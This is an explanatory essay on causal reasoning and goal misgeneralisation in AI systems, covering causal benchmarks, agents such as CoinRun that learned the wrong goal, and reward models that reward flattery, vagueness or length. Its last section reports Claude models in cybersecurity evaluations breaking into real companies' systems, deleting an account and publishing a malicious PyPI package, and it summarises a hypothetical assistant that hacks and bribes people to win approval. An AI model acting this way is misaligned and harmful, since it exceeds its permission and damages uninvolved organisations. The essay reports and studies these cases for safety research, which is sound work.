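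An example of a counterfactual question is "This old patient took the drug and did not recover. Would she have recovered without it?" Suppose that out of every 100 old patients, 20 recover with the drug and 80 do not, while 30 recover without it. If the drug never helps anyone, the 20 who recover with it would have recovered anyway, so only 10 of the other 80 would have recovered without it. If all 20 recover because of the drug, then the 30 who would recover without it are all among the 80. The chance that she would have recovered without the drug is therefore between 12.5% (10/80) and 37.5% (30/80). Even a perfect trial could not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Her doctor would need to know how the drug works to narrow it.

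Each level needs information that the one below it doesn't supply. Richens and Everitt cite a theorem that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Researchers who test language models often use the terms more loosely. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the upper two levels with the questions "What if I do...?" and "What if I had done...?" It notes that by "intervention" it means an action introduced into a written situation, not a change to the process that generates the data.

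Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two early benchmarks in 2023. Corr2Cause gives a model a set of correlations and a causal claim, and the model has to decide whether the claim follows. CLadder has questions at all three of Pearl's levels, with answers computed from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Both test more than common-sense facts that a model could have read. But the questions supply the evidence, so neither benchmark can show whether a model would look for an unmentioned confounder.

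### Knowing the fact, drawing the inference, acting on it

A model that recommends the drug could have gone wrong in three ways. It might lack the information that age affects both prescription and recovery. It might have this information but fail to compare patients of the same age. Or it might correctly work out that the drug is harmful and recommend it anyway, perhaps because it fails to use that result later in a long report. More information would supply the missing fact and a statistics program might correct the faulty comparison, but neither would help a model whose recommendation contradicts its own conclusion.

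A score based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish between these failures, which Zhao and colleagues list among the main weaknesses of existing tests. They also report that GPT models tended to infer causes where there were none, while Qwen models often declined to infer a cause even when the text contained enough evidence. On a test where most of the causal claims were true, the GPT models' tendency would raise their scores and could be mistaken for skill.

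*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating knowledge from inference by varying how much help the questions gave. It tested ten models on 15 classic statistical traps, using 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets of more than 500 records each. The easiest version of a question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, earning 41% of the available marks when it read the raw data and 43% when it could write and run code.

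Hints improved o4-mini's scores far more than code did. Without code, it scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. So it often missed problems that it could partly handle when they were pointed out, but it also lost many marks when the question said exactly what to do. Code raised its score on the hardest questions to 33%. Some of the gap between the easiest and hardest questions may come from the marking, since an answer on Simpson's paradox earns full marks only if it acknowledges the confounder and calls the overall figure misleading, which the hardest question doesn't ask for.

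Better arithmetic would not be enough to avoid these mistakes, because the right analysis depends on what caused what, and a table of figures doesn't show that. In Berkson's paradox, another of the 15, two unrelated diseases each send people to hospital. Hospital patients who don't have one of the diseases are more likely to have the other, since something must have brought them in. Looking only within this subgroup is therefore misleading, whereas Simpson's paradox misleads people who don't look within subgroups.

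A model's prior assumptions can also override the data. Du and colleagues invented a drink, named it either HealthPlus or UltraSugar, and simulated data in which it was either good or bad for people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered according to the name in all four combinations of name and data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial every time, so each model was right in two cases out of four. This is only an illustration, and outside a test, a drink's name is often a clue to its contents.

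None of the ten models is newer than o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The main results don't include human scores. Three doctoral students in statistics marked 150 answers, but only to check the automatic grader. Du and colleagues note that people without statistical training often make the same mistakes, so a low score doesn't show that a model is worse than the person who would otherwise do the analysis.

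*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the inference in a different way. A model answers a question, answers it again after the premises are changed, and answers it a third time after the change is undone. A model that handles both changes properly should return to its first answer, whether or not that answer was right. Most models were more accurate than consistent on a set of school mathematics problems, which Lin and colleagues read as a sign of memorised answers, but the models were generally more consistent than accurate on questions about short computer programs. The models were small, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and each could see its first answer when it gave its last, so it could also have been consistent by copying.

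*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 open counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Because these questions have no single correct answer, another model, GPT-5.4, turned each answer into a graph of causes and effects, checked whether the text supported each link, and then marked the answer against a list of points for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and the other four scored between 52 and 56. The models answered in plain text without tools, and newer versions of the top two have since been released.

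Among GPT-5.5's weak answers, those that scored below 60, 49% had an inference error, meaning a missing or unsupported link in the causal chain, and only 15% drifted from the premise. But the score measures whether an explanation is coherent, so a false explanation can still score well. The questions are also more open-ended than Pearl's counterfactuals, which have definite answers once the causal model is fixed. As in the test by Du and colleagues, people helped to check the marking, but the main results don't show how well people would have answered the questions themselves. Human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.94 and with the automatic score at 0.83.

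### Learning from fixed data how to experiment

In all of these tests, the model works only with the information it is given. A system that could run its own experiments could test which correlations are causal instead of guessing. Kirk and Krueger doubted that training on fixed data could produce causal understanding, and Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of its data stays at the level of association.

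Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this claim directly in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They asked whether an agent could learn to carry out new experiments by reading about other people's. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of an expert working with five variables, A to E, which influenced one another in a pattern that changed every time. The expert first altered each variable to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

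In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then put the agent in systems where E depended most strongly on D, and told it to maximise E. The agent experimented, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value of E or following the strongest correlation. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when that combination of five was absent from its training.

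They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which one feature of an object, such as its colour or shape, determined the reward. The model then had to discover by experiment that a third feature, which had never determined the reward in the examples, now did. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

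Lampinen and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing passive data from observational data. A reader of a scientific paper didn't run the experiment, but the paper still records the results of an intervention. This explanation is consistent with the box example of Ortega and colleagues, in which the expert acted on knowledge that never appeared in the records. Everything the expert with the five variables learned was visible in the records, so an imitator could learn it the same way.

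Fixed data can therefore teach a strategy for finding causes, even if the data can't reveal the causes in a system the learner has never seen. The experiments covered only small systems without feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues say they are not claiming that passive learning is as good as learning by acting. The strategy also requires a chance to intervene, which an agent running a power grid may not get.

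### Repairing a system by experiment

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well current models investigate in practice. In the main test, the output of a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. The model can adjust about 25 controls and run up to 15 experiments. In each experiment it can measure 400 units as they are or change any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, and it may write code to analyse the results. It then recommends a fix and explains the cause. An answer passes only if the fix achieves at least 90% of the best available improvement and the explanation is mostly right.

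The role of each control was assigned at random, so knowing how greenhouses usually work does not help a model. A model could learn what each control did only by experiment, so its failure can't be explained by a lack of prior knowledge.

The test covered some of the newest models. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra's answers were acceptable in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53% of cases, whether or not it explained the cause correctly. A simple script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them found one in 51%. However, the script kept all its data in memory, while the models saw only their latest result, their own notes and whatever they retrieved with code. The main results include no human scores for comparison.

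Chen and colleagues could trace where each investigation stopped. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model reached each stage during its first run. A "true control" is one that acts on the actual cause.

| Model | Tested a true control by itself | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
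| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Once a model had run a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 more often stopped early, without testing the right control in the right direction, and in some systems the correlations suggested the wrong direction. The two GPT-6 models usually found the right control but missed the right dose or a second necessary control.

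Models could find a working fix without understanding the problem, as only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause. This may not matter for a single repair, but a model that draws the wrong lesson from a success could apply it to the next system.

A companion test used questions that specify what the model has to find out. Nine of the 17 models scored at least 96% on simple questions, such as whether one variable affects another, with at least one version of the surrounding software. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder questions, though it almost never repaired a production system. This test provided more evidence that models fail to use what they find. In one version without a turn limit, models that obtained strong evidence answered correctly 91% of the time, but a third of the failed attempts had also included such evidence.

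These results support the first assumption, but part of the gap came from the test's restrictions on memory. GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% when it could see the whole conversation instead of only its notes. The scores also vary between runs, with GPT-6.1 Sol getting 43%, 22% and 31% on the same cases. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the failures on systems with two independent causes, which no model repaired more than 6% of the time.

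The evidence on whether the gap will last is more mixed. In 2025, the best model in the test by Du and colleagues scored only about 60%, even when the question named the confounder. In a 2026 test, many models answered well-specified questions almost perfectly but still struggled with open-ended investigation. The two tests differ too much to measure a trend, but they suggest that some parts of the gap are closing much faster than others.

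### What a robust agent must have learned

Benchmarks can only cover a sample of the situations a system might face. Richens and Everitt took a more general approach and proved that, under certain conditions, an agent must have learned what causes what in order to cope with many kinds of change.

They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much worse it does on average than the best possible agent. If U is the utility, meaning a number for how good the outcome is, π is the agent's policy for making decisions and π* is the best policy, then

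regret = E[U under π*] − E[U under π].

An agent with zero regret is optimal. The theorem concerns agents whose regret stays below some limit δ across a large set of shifts. Each shift changes a variable in the environment without regard to the others, for example by fixing it at one value or adding a constant to it. The set also includes mixtures, in which one change happens with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. The agent knows which shift or mixture applies but can't retrain.

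The proof shows how to recover a causal model by watching when the agent changes its mind. Suppose a system predicts whether a power line will overload, and earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. We want to know q, the probability of an overload when somebody opens a certain switch. We tell the system that with probability p somebody will open the switch, and that otherwise engineers will isolate the line so that it can't overload. The chance of an overload is then pq, and an optimal system predicts one only if pq is above 1/2. We raise p slowly from zero. If the system switches its prediction at p = 0.625, then

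q = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

We can repeat this with the switch closed. If the prediction now changes at p = 0.833, the probability of an overload is 0.6, so opening the switch raises the risk by 20 percentage points. We have inferred this causal effect from the system's decisions, without asking about it directly. (When q is below 1/2, the same method works with a mixture in which the line otherwise always overloads.) Richens and Everitt show that enough queries of this general kind let us recover the whole network of causes that influence the utility.

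The estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. If the system's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch its prediction at any p between about 0.56 and 0.69, so our estimate of q could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. When the regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

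The theorem has several restrictions. The agent's decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines the utility, so the theorem covers a system that predicts overloads but not one that operates the switches. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose actions change the world, because this restriction mainly simplifies the proof. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent has nothing to adapt to, and the agent must cope with shifts in every variable in the environment. A few finely balanced environments are exceptions to the theorem.

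"Learned" here means only that an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. The agent may be unable to state the model, and researchers may not find it as a distinct part of a neural network. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. No method can produce one from training data that don't contain enough information to identify the causes.

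A follow-up by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covers agents that do change their environment. It assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, that the rules stay the same and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent has to achieve goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The new theorem concerns the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. An observer can estimate it from the agent's choices between pairs of goals, with an error of at most

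√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent gets better or handles longer goals. If an agent achieves 80% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most 0.11. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that even less general agents contain enough information to recover a model.

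### A limit on ability that leaves room for failure

The 2024 theorem is reassuring in one way. A system with a badly wrong causal model must perform poorly under at least some distribution shifts, so causal confusion limits how robustly capable it can be, as Kirk and Krueger expected. This gives some support to inability arguments, because a confused system that tried to seize power would probably have to act in conditions it had never encountered, where its plans would likely fail.

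The same theorem is consistent with a system that performs well in many familiar situations and fails in a new one. An agent that copes with fewer shifts can get by with an incomplete causal model, and Richens and Everitt expect such agents to have partial causal knowledge. The results from Chen and colleagues show how uneven performance can be. On the full set of 540 production systems, Claude Opus 5.5 found a working fix for 72% of those where one control improved only the reported output and not the real objective, 65% of those whose hidden cause it could reach through only one setting, and 2% of those with two independent causes. An operator who had tested it only on the first two kinds of problem might reasonably have trusted it with the third.

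Richens and colleagues point out that rare events are a particular weakness. Suppose an event follows some action once in a thousand times. For the same agent, with 80% of the best success rate on goals of up to 51 steps, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.007, which is seven times the event's probability. The agent's record is compatible with a model in which the event never happens, or one in which it happens eight times in a thousand. The maximum error doesn't fall to the size of the probability until the agent can handle goals of about 2,500 steps. If the event would bring down the grid, an operator could watch the agent succeed at long and difficult tasks for years and still have little idea how it would handle that event.

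## CoinRun: a game agent that learned the wrong goal

A system that is wrong about what earns its reward can become very good at something nobody asked it to do. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the agent earns a reward only by touching the coin.

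In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When they tested the agent on levels where the coin was somewhere else, it still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

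The agent's success rate is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by chance. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. They think the agent's small advantage probably came from surviving better. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible in a similar test, and their agent's average reward hardly changed.

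Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall to find out what it was heading for instead of the coin. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it had apparently learned to move right, not to find the wall. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it across 950 images. The critic had therefore learned to value reaching the wall, a different wrong goal from moving right.

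### Why the reward could not settle it

In the training levels, an agent that aimed for the coin would have earned exactly the same reward as one that aimed for the end of the level, so the reward did not favour either goal. Adding more levels of the same kind would not have changed this. The outcome depended on which goal was easier to learn, and moving right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin.

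The agent's mistake is causal confusion about what produces reward, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) makes this link explicitly. Touching the coin caused the reward, but in training, reaching the end always coincided with it. After researchers moved the coin, an agent that reached the end got the reward only if it hit the coin by accident.

The CoinRun agent learned by acting from the start, unlike de Haan's imitators, which learned from recordings and recovered once they could experiment. Yet 200 million steps of practice did not correct it. The agent could not move the coin, and touching the coin ended the level, so it never reached the end without being rewarded. Only the level designers could separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end, by placing the coin elsewhere.

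Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more variation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

It is a little surprising that 2% was enough, because an agent that ignores the coin loses so little reward. If it still hits the coin in half of the changed levels, it loses only 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that a wrong goal can survive training when the situations that would expose it are this rare, since the average reward is still almost as high as it could be. The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest regret instead of maximising its average reward. Levels with a moved coin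 produce a large regret however rare they are, so training concentrates on them. The paper reports promising results, although the method needs an environment that can produce such levels.

Other games needed more variation to train on. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger area around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. So we can't use CoinRun's 2% figure to predict how much variation another task would need.

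### A definition, and an agent that followed the wrong leader

Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind safety paper discussed at the start, and his colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation in a way that applies to any learning system. In the new situation, the model must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must fit some other goal but not the intended one. A model counts as capable of a task if it would do the task well with a better prompt, or with little retraining compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour fits a goal if an observer can describe it as pursuing that goal well. The model doesn't need an inner representation of the goal or any desire to achieve it. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

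One of their examples is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. Although the penalties were among its inputs, the agent followed the new partner just as skilfully and kept being penalised, a fault that nobody had designed it to show.

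In another test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. This was a capability failure, and a much less harmful one. An agent that did nothing or moved at random usually scored 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the bad partner ended well below zero.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then shuffled the options. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy under the same training, but across all the model families, size alone did not predict which models would fail.

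Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics. In one case, a model correctly worked out that one drink cost two dollars more than another, then chose option A, which was three dollars. An automatic judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of the answers from Qwen2.5 3B. A stricter check that looked only at the final number in the reasoning found this pattern in 19%.

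Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. This fixed some of them, but two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. The sample is small, and most real datasets have subtler flaws than a correct answer that is always in the same place. Still, the result is relevant to whether a gap lasts, because a developer who retested some of these models only on mathematics could have thought the problem was fixed.

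### Rewards learned from human judgements

In all these experiments the reward itself was correct. Developers of language models often have no formula for a good answer, so they collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the probability that people prefer B is

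exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, so a feature that often appears in the preferred answers can raise the score even if it had nothing to do with why people preferred them.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage in the three simulated robot tasks that Kirk and Krueger had treated with caution. The table compares robots trained on the learned reward with those trained on the true one.

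| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a point | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded movement brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to raise the score as the spoon moved backwards, but not to stop raising it at the mouth, so the robot got a higher score by moving the spoon behind the person's head. The learned reward also scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the robots' training.

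Tien and colleagues used more than 52,000 comparisons, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. But a computer generated the comparisons from the true reward, and the reward models had no pretraining, so Kirk and Krueger's other reason for caution still applies. Tien and colleagues also distinguish their problem from goal misgeneralisation, in which the true reward is present throughout training. Their robots were instead trained to maximise an incorrect reward.

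Reward models for language have similar faults. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared people's judgments of which version was better with the rankings from four reward models. On average, the models' rankings differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness.

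Some of these preferences were present in the training data, but only weakly. When one answer used jargon and the other didn't, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with being preferred at +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The reward models had apparently learned strong preferences from slight regularities in the data.

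To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature and the preferred answer did not. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose for lists (12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (40.6% to 44.4%), which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. They tested only single questions in English, so the figures may not carry over to long conversations.

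This method requires somebody to list the irrelevant features first. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries to avoid this by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie, so that the reward model learns to ignore differences that don't help answer the question. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features inside the model. The reward from its model stayed nearly constant as mathematical answers got longer, while the other reward models in the comparison strongly favoured shorter answers. A developer who expected every reward model to favour long answers would have corrected those other models in the wrong direction.

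### Whether incompetence is misalignment

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, argues that people wrongly take comfort from AI's stupid mistakes. In its example, a military drone shoots a child. The drone might be unable to aim. Or it might have learned to shoot people in hats, because the soldiers in its training data all wore hats and the civilians didn't, and the child was wearing one. The post applies the second explanation to several familiar faults. For example, language models can write "I don't know", but they make up answers because training rewarded guessing. Coding assistants can leave a failing test alone, but they rewrite it because training rewarded passing tests.

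A reader replied that this view makes any departure from ideal behaviour, even an ordinary bug, an alignment problem. In the reader's view, alignment deserved its own name because it described a new kind of failure, in which a machine behaves as if it were actively hostile. The reader thought most of the post's examples did not fit this description.

The definition from Shah and colleagues answers part of this objection, because it excludes systems that aren't competently doing something else, such as a program that crashes or a drone that can't aim. But the definition is still broad. Shah and colleagues apply it to a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and they describe the classifier's goal as detecting rulers. By similar reasoning, a spreadsheet that sorts a column in the wrong order sorts competently but has the wrong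 goal, and hardly anyone would call it misaligned.

Langosco and colleagues use a narrower definition, limited to reinforcement learning, because they find skills and goals hard to separate in systems that only classify. They ask whether a sequence of moves is more probable from an agent seeking some reward or from a device following simple rules. In a small grid world, a path that led reliably to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a path that mostly wandered had a probability of 0.07. They made these paths by hand, though, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

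The post is right that a bad result doesn't show a lack of ability, but each of its examples needs its own evidence. If a little retraining gets a model to admit ignorance at the right times, the model probably already had the skill and was using it for something else, but if that takes a lot of new training, "incompetent" describes it better.

Whether a system lacks a skill or has learned the wrong goal affects what happens as it improves. A system that lacks a skill tends to fail visibly, and more training usually helps. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarded. Improving its model of the world would normally reduce its mistakes, but if its model of reward is biased, the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong goal, just as the hat-shooting drone would become more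 dangerous with better aim.

There are exceptions. An unskilled system can fail invisibly if its wrong answers sound confident, and a skilled system with the wrong goal can be as harmless as the CoinRun agent. But a tester who confuses a lack of skill with a wrong goal can draw a dangerous conclusion. Someone who saw only the answers Qwen2.5 3B gave after the biased training might have argued that it was safe because it couldn't do the mathematics, even though much of its reasoning was correct.

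### From a missed coin to a catastrophe

CoinRun helps explain how an agent can be highly competent and still have a lasting causal confusion. The agent played skillfully and was confused only about what earned its reward. More practice on the same levels would have improved its skills without correcting its goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to make this point about much more powerful systems, whose designers could specify a goal perfectly and still get a system that pursues a different one.

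None of these experiments comes close to existential harm. Shah and colleagues use a hypothetical story about a coding assistant to show how the same kind of failure could lead there. The assistant is rewarded when people click a button to accept its work, and it learns to seek the clicks. It eventually hacks into financial systems and uses the stolen money to bribe people to click. They call the story speculative and expect it not to happen as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The assistant would have to recognise human opposition, hide from it and defeat it, which the agents in the games could not do. Shah and colleagues also note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little help in estimating how often it would occur in practice.

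CoinRun was easy to fix because the researchers already knew that the coin's position mattered. In wider use, developers would have to think of every feature that stayed the same during training and might later change. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the easy availability of clean water in rich countries as examples.

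## Claude models that took real companies for a simulation

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent never had to tell the two apart. AI agents that practise breaking into computers are in a similar position, because their targets are usually imitations that they can attack without harming anyone. In several tests in 2026, some of the targets that Claude models could reach were real, and the models attacked them.

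The first account came on 30 July, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had begun checking its records a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, which made up three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. (These figures don't give a rate of misbehaviour among models with live access, because the larger number includes runs in which a model never reached the internet.)

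All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look, so the Claude models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break out of anything.

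On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment that corrected its July account. The original search had missed some runs, including a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In July Anthropic had written that the models attacked because they took their targets for part of the exercise, and had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew that explanation, because it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and described their behaviour as misalignment.

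### What each model made of its target

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional company in its exercise. It turned to the real company after failing to reach its goal through the fictional one. It reached several hundred rows of the real company's data, and in one run it also deleted a user's account. In all four runs, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

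Researchers later reopened the record of one run at various points and questioned the model. 89% of the time it said the company was real, and 75% of the time it said it was authorised to access the system. When they then asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had no permission.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and expected the fictional company's computers to install it. Early on, it reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could see was fake. It did so partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections, and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. That date was correct, but it may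 have looked invented because it was later than the model's training data. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this was a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's system, which it took for a target meant for other contestants. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

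In July, Anthropic observed that only the newest of the three models had recognised a real target and stopped without prompting, and said this was consistent with the idea that more advanced models respond more appropriately. It also warned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence.

The warning was justified, because when researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually.

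Whether a model stopped also depended on whether it had a working way to quit. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but the quit command didn't work, and the model then attacked an outside organisation. In another set of replays, researchers gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. It used the command every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

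### Whether understanding the situation would have been enough

Anthropic concluded in July that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation. In one sense this is obvious, since the same commands are an exercise on a practice machine but a break-in on a company's machine. Researchers use the term situational awareness for a model's grasp of where it is running and what its actions will affect. They often treat it as a dangerous capability, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during the test and badly afterwards, but in these incidents the models needed it to act safely.

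Opus 4.7 is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim, because it correctly identified the company as real and still did the most serious damage in the July report. Its mistake was about what it had permission to do. In replays with no changes, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition in the user's instructions cut it to zero. The claim therefore holds for Opus 4.7 if "understanding its situation" includes knowing what it has permission to do.

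Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The research model's figures were closer over the period when it was weighing the question, at 66% out of context and 31% in the run.

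Mythos 5 was therefore able to read the evidence, so "capability failure" is an awkward description. By Shah and colleagues' standard, it had the skill, since a different prompt brought it out. But it failed to use that skill over a long run in which the evidence weighed against finishing the task. Soon after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in about 15%, though the evidence had not weakened.

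Changing what the model said about its situation often did not change its actions. Just before the model committed to its plan, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

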